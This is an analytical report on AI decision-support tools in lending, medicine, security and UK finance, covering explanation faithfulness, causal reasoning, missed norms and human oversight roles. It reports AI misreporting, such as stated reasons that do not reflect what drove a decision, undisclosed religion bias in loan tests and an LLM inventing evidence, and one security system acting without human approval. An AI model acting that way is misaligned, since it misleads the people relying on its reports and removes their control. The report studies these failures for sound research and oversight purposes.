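# How well AI decision-support tools explain their outputs, reason about causes and follow organisational norms, and where humans must remain

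## What AI decision support is and where its limits lie

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, forecast, ranking, analysis or recommendation to use in making a decision. For example, a bank's software estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, a hospital's software identifies patients who may need extra help to stay out of hospital, and a manager asks a chatbot which of three suppliers to choose. Someone in the organisation is still responsible for each decision, but the tool changes what that person knows or believes when making it.

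People who work with such tools report three recurring weaknesses: the tools explain their outputs poorly, treat predictors of an outcome as its causes, and miss rules and customs that everyone in the organisation takes for granted. How much these weaknesses matter depends on the type of tool and on the job of the people around it.

### Three types of tool

Analysts fit a predictive model to past cases and use it to estimate an outcome for a new one. A hospital's model might take a patient's age, diagnoses and earlier admissions and return only a number, such as a 22 percent chance that the patient will be back within thirty days. A nurse then uses a list of patients ranked by that chance to decide whom to call.

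A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can answer questions, analyse information and make recommendations in ordinary language. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of a text, then usually train it further on human feedback. A purchasing manager can paste in three suppliers' offers, ask which is best, and get a recommendation with reasons. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) summarises decision-support research suggesting that LLMs can also generate alternative scenarios and let users query a company's databases in plain language.

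An agent is an LLM that carries out a task in several steps and can use software on its own. For example, a sales director might ask an agent why orders fell in the north. The agent queries the order database, writes and runs code, draws charts and delivers a report that recommends closing a warehouse. Along the way it makes dozens of small decisions, such as which months to compare and which records to drop, and the director may never hear of them.

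The types overlap in practice. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with LLMs and found 17 roles for the LLM. These included serving as the predictive model, putting another model's output into words, and giving a second opinion on a person's judgement.

### One refused loan

Lending shows all three weaknesses. In *AI Trust in business processes*, Jan, Ishakian and Muthusamy (2020) listed lending among the business processes where AI could cut costs. They argued that business users held back because they did not trust the models, and that these users, who were experts in their own field but rarely data scientists, needed explanations in their own vocabulary.

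Suppose a bakery asks its bank for a $60,000 loan to replace two ovens. The bank's predictive model puts the chance of default at 14 percent, above the bank's cut-off of 10 percent, so the software recommends refusal. The loan officer has three questions.

An explanation is an account of how a tool arrived at a particular output. The officer's screen lists heavy overdraft use, a recent change of address and a trade with many closures as reasons for recommending refusal. That explanation is faithful only if those factors actually produced the 14 percent score. An LLM given the bakery's file could write a sensible paragraph about thin margins in the food trade even if margins had played no part in the score. Chappidi and colleagues noted that many of the papers in their review neither evaluated nor discussed whether such explanations were faithful.

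A justification gives the reasons an organisation can defend for a decision, whether or not those reasons affected the tool's output. The bank may well be able to defend a refusal by citing overdraft use alone. The officer could then give that reason in the letter, but it would not show what determined the score.

**Would the bakery repay a smaller loan?** The officer can enter $30,000 as the loan amount and get a new score, say 9 percent. But the officer wants the causal effect, the difference an action makes to an outcome compared with not taking it, and the score is based on past loans whose sizes officers chose. If officers reduced the amount for firms whose finances worried them, small loans will look riskier than they are; if small loans went mostly to cautious owners with savings, they will look safer. In both cases the firm's financial health is a confounder, a factor that influences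 both the action taken (the size of the loan) and the outcome (repayment), and so distorts the comparison. The problem would shrink if the model had every fact that past officers acted on, but officers also act on phone calls and impressions that nobody entered in a database.

*Machine learning in business process management* (2024), a review of research on business processes, distinguishes two kinds of causal question. One is about the effect of an intervention, such as what will happen if the bank lends less, and the other is a counterfactual asked in hindsight, such as whether the bakery would have repaid if the bank had lent less. The review describes methods for answering either as a promising direction for future work, which suggests that a loan officer in 2024 would rarely have found them in ordinary software.

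**Does the bank's treatment of long-standing customers apply?** A norm is a standard for how work should be done. Some norms are written in law, policy or procedure, and others are customs and accepted exceptions. The bakery has banked at this branch for nineteen years. The bank's credit manual might allow officers to "take the relationship into account". Everyone at the branch also knows that officers should telephone such a customer before refusing, and that a relative's guarantee will usually settle the matter. The model may have a field for the age of the account, but that field only captures the statistical link between account age and default, not whether the bank owes a long-standing customer a phone call.

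Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that algorithms lack people's social conditioning and tacit knowledge, and that what people find hard to articulate is also hard to code. They note that coding even a speed limit takes many decisions. Their argument fits predictive models better than LLMs, since an LLM can read the credit manual and apply what it finds there. However, an LLM that relies on the manual would still miss the phone call, which the manual doesn't cover.

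Fixing one of these weaknesses does not fix the other two. With a perfectly faithful explanation of the 14 percent, the officer would still know nothing more about a $30,000 loan. A sound estimate for that loan would not settle what obligations the branch has to the baker.

### Four jobs for a person

The usual answer to such gaps is to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, correct or make a decision before it takes effect. Some laws require one. Crootof and colleagues distinguish this from a human on the loop, who oversees the process, and from off-the-loop systems, which involve no person. They also warn that the phrase "human in the loop" draws attention to one individual and away from everyone else who shapes the system.

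"Human in the loop" can describe very different jobs, and four of them need separate names.

| Role | When the person acts | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | From the start, with the tool's output as one input | The officer reads the file, talks to the baker, looks at the score and decides |
| Approving | After the tool proposes a decision, before it takes effect | The software drafts the refusal and the officer signs it or sends it back |
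| Handling exceptions | Only when a case falls outside the routine | The software settles ordinary applications, but a rule sends customers of more than ten years to the officer |
| Auditing | After decisions have taken effect | Each quarter a reviewer pulls 200 refusals and looks for mistakes |

Passing a case from the tool to a person is called escalation. Auditing falls outside the loop in the strict sense, because an auditor can get a rule changed or a case reopened only after the baker has received the letter.

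Researchers have graded the independence of machines for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles for the user, each giving the agent more independence than the last. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks. A consultant comments while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs sign-off for a consequential step. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper illustrates all five levels with the same agent working on the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. Designers therefore choose how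 much a tool does alone, and even a very capable agent can ask before every action.

Feng and colleagues' "approver" both approves cases and handles exceptions. An organisation has reason to separate these tasks because they fail in different ways. Someone who approves every case may start to sign without reading, which they call rubber stamping. An officer who signs a mistaken refusal shows overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output. Someone who handles exceptions sees only the cases the tool passes on, and Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. If the tool treats the bakery as a routine case, the officer never hears of it.

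### How many people use AI at work

National surveys measure AI use at work in general rather than decision support specifically. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* indicator, based on a random sample of US employees, put daily use at 16 percent in August 2026. About 32 percent used AI at least a few times a week, and 53 percent at least a few times a year. Daily use was 29 percent in finance and 44 percent in technology.

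The latest Census Bureau figures show that 25.0 percent of US establishments use AI and 28.2 percent expect to use it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms used it. In early May, the national rate was 19.8 percent and the rate in finance and insurance was 33.9 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

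Much of the use of AI at work is light or clerical. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of employed adults in a national tracker used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that this use took up only 6.3 percent of all working hours. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that workers used AI most for writing or editing (85 percent), followed by searching for information or technical help (50 percent) and analysing documents (47 percent). It also found that 45 percent of the firms with AI used it in strategy and business development, which is closer to decision support.

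Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the question asked. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several surveys from late 2025. According to TechInformed's report on the comparison, about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. The figures differ partly because some surveys count firms and others count workers. The Federal Reserve also pointed to question wording, to what each respondent can know, and possibly to a desire to give answers that sound good. Each survey probably also misses some predictive models, because a loan officer, for example, may not think of a scoring system the bank installed fifteen years ago as AI.

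### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews and surveys record what people notice and believe, but they do not measure how often a tool fails. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners about agents and heard worries about bias, over-reliance and a lack of transparency. None of the 22 had practical experience with such agents, so their answers are good evidence of what people in the field expected in 2025, but not of how agents behave.

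Users' experience is limited evidence of how often AI explanations fail. A loan officer will notice an explanation that looks silly but miss a false one that looks sensible, so complaints can run well below the true rate of failure. They can also run above it if a few bad cases stick in the memory. Surveys have the further problem that businesses that reply may differ from those that don't. About 117,000 businesses answered the questions that Bonney and colleagues analysed, but the response rate was only around 10 percent.

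Theory derives conclusions from stated assumptions. It can prove that no model, however large, can answer a certain kind of question from a certain kind of record, and this result also applies to tools that nobody has built yet. Someone who knows a particular bank has to judge whether its records meet the assumptions.

Researchers can measure a tool's failure rate by giving it tasks with known answers and counting the errors. To check an explanation, they can change the factor it names and see whether the tool's score changes. However, test conditions can differ from those at work. Chappidi and colleagues argue that most evaluations of LLMs consist of isolated questions and answers, while people at work use LLMs in long exchanges. In their trial on clinical diagnostic cases, the role they gave the LLM affected its output, so an error rate from one set-up may not apply to another. Test results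 also go out of date quickly. The most common model in the 113 papers they reviewed was GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

In field studies, researchers follow a tool's use in a working organisation through observation, records or both. Only field studies can reveal that a bank officer has learned to enter a slightly lower amount to get a score under the cut-off. But a new tool usually arrives together with new targets, new staff or new training, so researchers struggle to tell which of these changed the decisions. Findings from one bank may also have little relevance to another.

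Experiments address that difficulty through random assignment. Researchers randomly assign people to decide with or without the tool, or with and without an explanation. With enough participants, the difference between the groups' decisions is the causal effect of what the researchers varied. Where the right answer is known, researchers can also measure overreliance directly. However, experiments are less realistic than everyday work because the cases are short, the sessions last an hour or two, and participants never meet the people they turn down. Results carry more weight when the participants are professionals and the cases come from real files.

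## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Researchers have asked people in business process management, medicine, lending, shift work, recruitment and computer security about the AI tools around them. Respondents in almost every group mention poor explanations. Those in several groups also mention rules and exceptions that the tools miss, though they rarely call these norms. Almost nobody complains that a tool mistakes a predictor for a cause, so the interviews provide much better evidence of poor explanations and missed norms than of weak causal reasoning.

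### Who answered, and about which tools

Vu and colleagues held sessions of 60 to 90 minutes with their 22 specialists in business process management, the work of designing and supervising an organisation's routine procedures. Only 10 of the 22 knew the term "agentic AI", and many judged agents by their experience of robotic process automation, older software that repeats fixed steps. The specialists feared bias, a lack of transparency, cyberattacks, lost jobs, agents that make decisions without authority, and people relying on agents so much that their own judgement weakens.

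From these answers the researchers drew six recommendations. Organisations should:

1. set specific goals for an agent and estimate its costs;
2. keep it within legal, ethical and organisational rules;
3. settle who does what, including when a person steps in after a failure;
4. choose how much autonomy, human review and documentation each agent needs;
5. monitor its performance and prevent it from changing in unwanted ways;
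6. connect it to existing systems so that the organisation can go back to the old process.

The precautions listed are sensible, but none of the 22 participants had worked with an agent, so none had tried them.

Experience may change such views. In *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts who introduce AI into organisations and grouped their statements into broader themes. People who had encountered an AI tool's limits themselves had more realistic expectations and trusted the tool more, mainly where colleagues discussed what they had found and an enthusiast helped others. Evidence from seven interviews is at most suggestive, but it is a reason to treat the fears of people who have never used a tool as provisional.

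For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who had used an AI tool in their daily work for at least three months: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people whose jobs ranged from crew member at a chain to director of recruiting. Each demonstrated the tool to the researchers at the workplace. The tools marked suspicious areas on scans, suggested diagnoses, approved or refused loans, scheduled shifts and recommended candidates. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the interviews date from 2024 or earlier, because the researchers published a design exercise from the same sessions in 2024.

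For *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 892 Reddit posts about LLMs in security operations centres instead of questioning practitioners directly. These centres are the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and decide which of thousands of daily alerts deserve attention. The posts were written between December 2022 and September 2025, and about 97 percent came from a single forum.

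### Explanations that have to be passed on

In Lee and colleagues' study, explanation meant something different to each group because each used it differently. The doctors made the final decision themselves and used the software as a check. A radiologist wanted a bleed-detection tool to warn users when a scan differed from the tool's training data, or when the thickness of the image slices might reduce its accuracy. Several participants wanted to know which alternatives the software had considered and why it had rejected them. Experienced doctors wanted a short signal they could take in quickly and trainees needed the full reasoning to learn from, but the software gave everyone the same information.

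Software approved or refused the loans, and the bank employees, who had no say in the decision, told customers the result face to face. One loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, one approved and the other refused, and could only apologise to the second. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this arrangement, in which workers have to answer for outcomes they had little power to change.

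These employees did none of the four jobs that a human in the loop can have. They did not make, approve or audit decisions, and they had few means of handling exceptions. A customer would still assume that a person had considered the application. A justification alone would not have helped the employees much. It would have given a banker a defensible reason for refusal and a polite way to end the conversation, but the customer might have left to fix something that had not affected the score.

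Workers directed by software need more than an explanation of a single output. A crew member at a chain wondered why the software always assigned the same colleague to the bar, and suspected that it favoured faster workers. An explanation of one shift would not settle this, because the crew would need to know the criteria for assignments and see who had worked where over several weeks.

People in the security forums often praised LLMs for explaining things. Ten posts in Nath and colleagues' collection credited them with making obscure records readable, for example by turning a computer's event log into plain language. The complaints were about LLMs' own claims. Twenty-five posts concerned hallucinations, meaning false statements that an LLM presents as fact, and one contributor said that an LLM had invented evidence to support a wrong conclusion. Explaining a log is a separate ability from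 explaining one's own verdict on it, and a fluent explanation of the log can make people more likely to believe an explanation of the verdict that doesn't reflect how the LLM reached it.

Complaints about opacity are older than LLMs. Vu and colleagues cite earlier research in which employees struggled to follow the logic of robotic process automation. That software follows written rules, which in principle anyone could have looked up. Part of the problem, then, is that organisations do not show their staff how the software works, and a better model would not fix that.

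### Exceptions with nowhere to go

Two branch managers in Lee and colleagues' study described applicants who had gone bankrupt because of a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers judged from experience that the software's decision did not fit these applicants, but the software gave them little opportunity to record the circumstances or change the recommendation.

The managers may have been complaining that a customer bankrupted by a flood was a better risk than the score implied. The bank could check that against its own records if it recorded why people went bankrupt. Or they may have meant that a bank should not hold a flood against anyone, which is a norm that repayment data cannot confirm or refute. A "reason for bankruptcy" field on the form would help with the first concern but would only be a start on the second, because someone would still have to decide what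 the bank owes these customers.

Software can also make it harder for people to learn norms. Before automated scheduling, crew members asked a manager for a different station, bargained over exceptions and learned from colleagues how things were done. One crew member missed those connections after the software took over assignments. Lee and colleagues argue that the software had displaced the conversations through which workers raised concerns and made sense of their work. If they are right, a workplace that relies on such a tool for long enough will have fewer people who know the unwritten rules the tool misses.

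The business process specialists wanted agents to respect informal boundaries as well as corporate policy. One told Vu and colleagues that an agent should not change source systems or install applications by itself, because different teams manage those and have to coordinate. The agent may well have the necessary password, but a considerate employee would still talk to the other team first. Another specialist said that an agent should have the same framework as an employee, and asked what an employee would do when they ran into difficulties. An agent would need to be told whom to ask, which staff usually know already.

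Supplying written material solves part of this. A contributor to the security forums built an agent loaded with clients' policies, risk reports and lists of acronyms, which analysts could question. Others thought the work depended too much on context for an LLM to handle fully, or argued that even someone skilled at writing prompts needs an experienced analyst's knowledge to guide the model. These views can both be right, because the agent uses what clients have written down, while the objections concern what analysts have learned on the job.

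### Why few people complain about causes

Confusing prediction with cause does not appear as a theme in the business process interviews, the interviews with US workers or the analysis of the security forums. Übellacker reviewed earlier research on the limits people perceive in AI and listed mistrust, opacity, overreliance, bias, inconsistent performance, ethical worries and a poor grasp of context, but not causal reasoning.

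One likely reason is that causal mistakes are hard to see. A loan officer notices immediately when the screen shows no reasons. But if the bank lends the bakery $30,000 instead of $60,000 because the smaller loan had the better score, and the bakery then defaults, the officer will never learn how the larger loan would have turned out. It might have saved the business by paying for a second oven.

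Many of the tasks also require no causal reasoning. A radiologist who asks whether a scan shows bleeding wants the software to recognise something already there. Causal reasoning is needed later, when a doctor asks whether an operation would help.

Some requests for explanation are probably questions about causes. A banker who wanted to help refused customers asked Lee and colleagues, "Which levers do I need to pull?" The banker could have been asking which change to the application would get it approved by the software, or which change would make the customer more likely to repay. The answers may differ, because moving some debt to a relative's name might improve the score and leave the customer just as likely to default. The researchers reasonably treated the question as a need for explanation, but this means that a count of complaints about explanation includes some that are really about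 causes.

The researchers' categories also affect what these studies show about causal reasoning. Nath and colleagues sorted opinions under capabilities, efficiency, reliability, security and privacy, autonomy, and cost, so a comment that an LLM had misidentified the event that caused a breach would have fallen under capabilities or reliability. Vu and colleagues asked about autonomy, adaptability, collaboration with people and governance, which don't naturally lead to discussion of confounders.

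The business process specialists even listed root cause analysis, which means tracing a problem back to its source, among the promising uses of agents. One gave the example of processes that stall because of mismatched product codes or pricing errors. A causal claim about a mismatched code is easy to test, because someone can correct the code and see whether the order goes through. A claim that smaller loans make customers more reliable cannot be checked as quickly, so an agent's success with product codes is a poor reason to trust its causal claims about loans.

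At least one security analyst used an LLM to look for correlations in the data during complex investigations and reserved the critical thinking for a human. The analyst seems to have divided the work this way without relying on any theory.

The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that tools reason well about causes, and better evidence that users are badly placed to notice when tools get causes wrong.

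### What UK financial firms say

The best regular figures on understanding and automation come from two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which survey firms rather than individual users. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports responses from 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 34 percent said they completely understood the AI technologies in their operations, and 46 percent said they partly understood them. The firms attributed their partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which they understood less well than their own.

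In the same survey, 81 percent of firms using AI applied at least one explanation method, most often one that ranks or estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. Evidently, a firm can use such a method and still not claim to fully understand its AI. No one tested whether the firms that did claim full understanding had it.

About 55 percent of AI uses in 2024 involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Firms rated 62 percent of their uses as low in materiality, meaning they had little effect on the firm's business.

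The regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80 percent had deployed agents, and the same percentage used agents for decision support. Forty-six percent had agents that could act within preset rules, and 22 percent had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

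The two figures of 2 percent cannot be compared, because the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. A single firm may have dozens of uses, so the figures cannot show whether or how autonomy has changed.

The 2026 results give little reason to think that firms now understand their AI much better. Firms had blamed outside models for their partial understanding, and the share of AI systems provided by outside suppliers rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 39 percent in 2026. Among the systems that firms considered highly material, it rose from 35 to 53 percent. In 2026, 34 percent of respondents cited limited transparency into external AI systems as a constraint on adopting them.

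DIGIT reports that 94 percent of the firms answering the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. But only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

### Where respondents want a person to decide

Across sectors, respondents judged which tasks to leave to AI mainly by the stakes. The business process specialists would let agents handle low-risk work such as preparing data, but wanted people to make critical decisions and control system changes and external messages. They suggested giving agents simple tasks first and more freedom as trust grew. For routine work, they thought a record of the decision was enough, but for complex work they wanted to see how the agent had reached it.

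Security analysts were at least as cautious. Of the 47 opinions on autonomy that Nath and colleagues counted, 41 were negative. Contributors were content to have an LLM gather information, suggest what an alert might mean and propose a response. Only five posts described handing over whole classes of routine work. In one of these, a head of information security reported that an LLM-based system isolated computers and disabled suspicious accounts without waiting for human approval. In six posts, contributors argued that a human must be accountable when a missed attack harms people.

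One team on the forum used an LLM to handle frequent, low-impact alerts and pass only the outliers to a person. This form of escalation depends on the LLM recognising what is unusual, and another contributor argued that outliers are what LLMs handle worst. Neither gave figures, so the discussion does not settle the question.

The UK firms set similar limits for agents. No more than 9 percent expected to use them within a year for executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. In lending, however, the US bankers described software that was already approving and refusing customers, though these were automated underwriting tools rather than agents. Some organisations may be stricter with new technology than with older software that does the same job.

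The table shows what each group raised, by sector. The groups cannot be ranked against each other because some of the numbers are counts of people and others are counts of posts or firms.

| Sector and study | Limits that respondents named | Where a person decides, or should |
|---|---|---|
| Business processes: 22 interviews, Vu and colleagues | Lack of transparency and unauthorised decisions, both among the main risks. Root cause analysis appears as a use, not a limit | Critical decisions, system changes, external messages |
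| Medicine: 6 interviews, Lee and colleagues | Explanations without caveats or alternatives, and the same for experts and trainees | Every diagnosis |
| Lending: 5 interviews, Lee and colleagues | Unexplained refusals (at least 3 people), missed exceptions (at least 2), and no advice on what to change (at least 1) | Cases with circumstances that the software cannot record |
| Shift work, recruitment and other management: 5 interviews, Lee and colleagues | Hidden criteria for assignments, and fewer chances to negotiate exceptions | Challenges to recurring patterns, and departures from a recommendation |
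| Computer security: 892 posts, Nath and colleagues | Hallucinations (25 posts), including invented evidence. Some posts mention missing context | Any action with serious consequences |
| UK finance: 118 firms, Bank of England | Only partial understanding of the AI in use (46 percent of firms using or planning to use AI) | Critical or ambiguous decisions, in semi-autonomous uses |

Respondents tended to ask which decisions were important, and seldom asked which kinds of question a tool was bad at. Stakes are a natural but sometimes misleading guide to where humans are needed, because errors in seemingly harmless work can affect important decisions. For example, an agent preparing data can drop the wrong records and skew the report that leads a director to close a warehouse. The director will still believe that the important decision stayed with a human.

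Leaving a decision to a person may also achieve less than it appears to. The recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study could reject the software's recommendation, but found that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." If people have to justify only disagreement, busy people will tend to agree. Experiments with HR managers and analysts can test how strong that tendency is.

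### How far to trust the reports

The questions people are asked affect what they mention. The UK regulators gave firms a set of risks to rate, so a high rating shows that firms agree a risk matters, but not that they would have raised it unprompted. Lee and colleagues asked every participant about information needs, so explanations were very likely to come up, and Übellacker's whole subject was the limits of AI. The stories about medical bankruptcies look more spontaneous, because they are specific cases that the researchers are unlikely to have suggested.

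The security posts come closest to unprompted opinion, although other users' questions started many of the discussions. People there wrote most about what LLMs can and cannot do, and 174 of the 271 opinions on that subject were positive. Far fewer opinions were about reliability, but 55 of those 58 were negative, the highest share for any subject. Opinions on security and privacy, autonomy, and cost were also mostly negative. The posters wanted correct answers, or answers they could check quickly, and few asked for better explanations as such. That may be peculiar to a technical profession whose members can often look at the raw data themselves, which a banker whose customer has been refused cannot do.

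Small samples limit what the interviews can show about frequency. Lee and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, and Vu and colleagues drew mostly on experts at selected multinationals. In Lee and colleagues' study, each role of the software also largely coincided with one sector, so the bankers' need for explanations they can pass on may come from having software decide, from the nature of lending, or from both. Studying a hospital where software refused treatments and doctors had to tell the patients would help to separate the two causes.

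The UK survey is larger but has a similar problem. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, encouraged all firms to respond before the survey closed on 31 July, but firms with more AI probably had more reason to do so. The finding that 80 percent of firms had agents covers only the 105 that completed the full version of the survey. The share among all 196 respondents could be anywhere from 43 percent, if none of the other 91 had agents, to nearly 90 percent, if all of them did.

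Some of the complaints are out of date, because the forum posts end in September 2025 and developers have since replaced the LLMs that contributors complained about. In the UK survey, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind LLMs, made up 17 percent of AI uses in 2024. Generative AI made up 56 percent of AI systems in 2026. The categories and respondents differ, but the typical tool has clearly changed since 2024. Complaints about hallucination need retesting on current models. A more capable model alone does not fix problems such as a missing field for exceptions or a banker who cannot see the reasons for a refusal, because these come from how an organisation set up its software.

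Respondents' interests may also affect their answers. A radiologist who calls humans the gold standard is describing their own job. In 28 posts on the security forums, users said that LLMs were most likely to replace entry-level analysts, while in 20 they said that high-skill work inherently requires people. Experienced analysts could say this to protect their positions or because it is true, and their answers alone don't show which. People who manage others can instead favour following the system. A supply chain analyst complained to Lee and colleagues that workers who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

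Firms answering questions from their own regulators have an incentive to say they have written policies and use agents cautiously. Researchers can have interests too, and two of the five behind the business process interviews, including the interviewer, worked at SAP, which sells business software.

Reports of benefits need the same scrutiny as complaints. One security analyst reported that an LLM had cut the average time to assess an alert from about 45 minutes to under two. Another reported that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting an LLM as dealing with actual incidents. Their tools, alerts or standards for a finished assessment may have differed. Without records of the work itself, we cannot tell which experience is more common.

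## What an explanation of an AI output contains

Most of the AI-using firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey used some explanation method, but the US bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had little to tell refused customers. An explanation method can work as designed and still not answer a person's question.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

A popular method called SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, relies on Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. In a credit model, the inputs are the members and the score is what they divide. The software works out how much the score changes when it adds one input, then averages that change over every order in which it could add the inputs:

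$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, N is the set of all n inputs, and S is any group of inputs without i. v(S) is the average score given only the inputs in S. The square bracket is the change in that score from adding input i to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

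Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income and debt, and higher scores are better. For one applicant, the software finds these averages:

| Information about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Income alone | 60 |
| Debt alone | 40 |
| Income and debt | 45 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders. If income comes first, it adds 10 points (from 50 to 60) and debt then takes away 15 (from 60 to 45). If debt comes first, it takes away 10 points and income then adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes +7.5 and debt contributes -12.5. These sum to -5, the difference between this applicant's score of 45 and the average of 50.

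A loan officer might want to know that a good income counts for less in this model when the applicant has large debts, but the averages do not show this. Income added 10 points in one order and only 5 in the other. The +7.5 is income's share of the difference in score between this applicant and an average one, not the number of points a pay rise would add. Comparing the applicant only with approved applicants would give different numbers.

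The software also has to calculate a score from income alone, but the model cannot run without a debt value. The software therefore runs the model with other applicants' debts, one at a time, and averages the scores. Analysts can take those debts from all applicants or only from people with similar incomes. Using only people with similar incomes keeps the combinations of income and debt realistic, but it can assign a contribution to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one it does use.

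Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so software often samples only some of them. Two runs on the same applicant can therefore list different inputs as important (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*).

### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. The applicant with 45 points might be told that they would have been approved if their debt were 2,000 lower. Software can find this change by lowering the debt figure step by step, running the model each time, and stopping when the score reaches the bank's cut-off. It can also vary income, or debt and income together, and report the smallest change that works.

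*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a counterfactual. For an input x and a model f, it is the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). Someone has to choose how to measure distance, because no formula can settle whether owing 2,000 less is a smaller change than staying another year in the same job.

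Refused applicants will often find a counterfactual more useful than a list of contributions. Martens and colleagues contrast a list of the 100 most important inputs with a single statement that an extra 200 in income would have led to approval. They also note that such a statement can reveal a cut-off the bank wanted to keep secret.

### Questions these numbers leave open

Shapley values and counterfactuals both describe the model as it is, including its mistakes. The contributions of +7.5 and -12.5 would still add up correctly if 45 were a very poor estimate of this applicant's prospects. If the bank's records still include a loan that the applicant repaid last year, -12.5 accurately reflects the model's use of incorrect data.

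The numbers also do not show whether a reason is permitted. Suppose the model had a third input, postcode, with a contribution of -8. Whether the bank may use postcodes depends on law and policy, which are not part of the SHAP calculation. The absence of gender from the list does not prove equal treatment, because other inputs can stand in for it.

Paying off 2,000 of debt would raise the score, but it would not necessarily improve the chance of repayment. Martens and colleagues say that even data scientists trained in causal methods have trouble distinguishing what causes a change in the model's output from what causes a change in the real world.

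People can also mistake a list of important inputs for the software's conclusion. In an invented example from the same paper, software predicts that a defendant has a low risk of reoffending and lists unstable employment, little community support and a criminal record as the most important inputs. The judge overlooks the prediction and throws out a plea agreement because of the list.

### When the explanation is generated text

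SHAP and counterfactual software run the model many times to produce their explanations. But when a manager asks an LLM why it preferred one supplier, it usually generates more text, the same way it generated the recommendation. That text may reflect what produced the recommendation, but nothing in the process guarantees that it does.

Even the figures in such a text may have no calculation behind them. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper about explaining business processes that run with little human involvement, describes an LLM-based agent that scores suppliers' proposals. Price counts for 30 percent, delivery time and compliance for 25 percent each, and reputation for 20 percent. A fictional supplier scores 5, 4, 3 and 4 out of 10 on these criteria, for a weighted total of 4.05, below the threshold of 5. The sample explanation predicts that meeting the compliance requirements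 would raise the total to 6.3, but raising compliance from 3 to a perfect 10 would bring it to only 5.8. The sample also lists "causal-inference" and "SHAP-style" as its techniques. The researchers were illustrating a design and did not test its accuracy, but a supplier who received this explanation would have little reason to doubt the 6.3.

A careful reader with a calculator can catch an error like that one, but most unfaithful explanations contain no such error. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that an answer can be correct and complete even though the stated reasoning did not cause it, so a checklist applied to the text will not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires changing something, such as the input, and seeing what happens to the answer.

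### Tests of stated reasons

**Factors that go unmentioned.** *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs as loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers. Another LLM proposed factors that might affect their decisions and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one of those factors. The researchers looked for factors that shifted a model's decisions but that the model cited as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

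Across 2,500 loan applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, and they usually did not cite the wording either.

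A loan officer who reads one file at a time cannot see effects this small, because each refusal comes with a sensible financial reason. The main doubt about the results is that an LLM that rewrites an application to change one factor may change others too. A quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate factors, but some flawed pairs of applications may have passed it.

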